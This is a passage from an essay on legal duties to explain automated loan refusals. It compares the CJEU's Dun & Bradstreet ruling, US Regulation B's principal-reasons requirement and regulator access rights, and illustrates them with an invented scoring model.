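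The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. According to the CJEU's digest of the judgment, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step of the process would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must enable the customer to understand which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complicated.

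The CJEU also suggested a better approach, telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the loan applicant that a debt of $24,000 would have led to approval. The CJEU left the Austrian court to decide whether such information would be enough. A single counterfactual might not be, because it can leave out other facts that the system used.

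The words "actually applied" rule out explanations that are merely plausible. If the bank's model refused every applicant from the east of the city, a letter giving the applicant's debt as the reason would be unlawful, even if debt closely matched the pattern of refusals. The judgment in effect imposes the fidelity condition that Peleška and Krutský wanted to add to Dorsch and Moll's theory.

Applicants and loan officers also need explanations for different purposes. The officer has to decide whether to follow a recommendation, while the applicant wants to find any mistake, contest the decision or improve the next application. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social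 affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

### Principal reasons in the United States

Regulation B, a US rule on fair lending, entitles refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender must either give the reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender therefore can't meet this duty by showing that its scoring system has an excellent record.

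The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires less than the CJEU in one respect, because a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The bureau also thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. This fits the research showing that people prefer explanations with few causes. But if a notice gave only the word "debt", the loan applicant wouldn't know that owing $8,000 less would have been enough.

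The rule requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose these factors even if the applicant can't see why they matter. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car.

Even so, an accurate notice can depend on a choice of comparison. The CFPB accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those who only just passed had the following average effects on their scores in the invented loan model:

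| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Applicants who only just passed | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Difference | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

This applicant falls short only on debt when compared with all applicants, whose average effects are zero. Compared with those who only just passed, the applicant also falls short on time in the job, so the bank could add "length of employment" to the notice, even though the feature graph shows seven years in the job counting in the applicant's favour. Both notices would be accurate, but an applicant who didn't know which comparison the bank used could easily misunderstand the second.

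The interpretation also covers decisions that a person and a system make together. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls into a grey band and the officer refuses the loan after a further review, the reasons must come from both the score and that review. The bank therefore needs a record of what the officer considered, which the model's explanation can't provide.

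### What regulators need

A regulator has to check whether a company obeys the law across thousands of decisions, so it may need the formula and data that would be useless to an applicant. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a company claiming trade secret protection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't have a rule that trade secrets always override the applicant's right.

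The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office similar access to the systems it supervises, such as those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can fine those that supply misleading information. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the authorities that monitor the market.

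With this access, an authority could discover unfair treatment that no applicant could see from a single letter, such as the refusal of everyone from the east of the city. An explanation of how the system works is more useful to the authority than to a loan officer, provided the authority has staff who can interpret it correctly.

### How far the rules support each side

These rules fit better with the modest version of the theory of mental models, in which people learn which facts a system uses, what effect those facts have and where the system tends to fail. None of them supports the strict version. They don't require anyone to teach loan officers or applicants how a system generates its outputs, and the CJEU rejected a full description of the steps as an explanation for the customer.

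Dorsch and Moll can find legal support for two of their three elements, because Regulation B requires reasons and the CJEU recommended a kind of counterfactual. No provision discussed here expressly requires the third, a confidence figure for each decision. Supporters of tested performance can cite the accuracy figures required by Article 13, but a lender still owes applicants an explanation even if its system is accurate.

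Legislators can require an explanation without knowing whether it works, so a legal duty to explain is not evidence that explanations work. A supplier could satisfy Article 13 with instructions that loan officers never open, and an officer who is fully aware of automation bias may still follow a mistaken recommendation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective, although Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar, less specific requirements.

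An applicant's rights exist mainly to let people challenge decisions, so experiments on trust and accuracy don't settle how valuable those rights are. Researchers could test whether explanations help people challenge decisions by giving volunteers refusal letters based on records with a planted error, such as a debt they had already repaid, and counting how many noticed it. More people would probably notice an error if the letter mentioned "a debt of $32,000" rather than only "debt", because a person who owed $24,000 could see at once that the figure was wrong.
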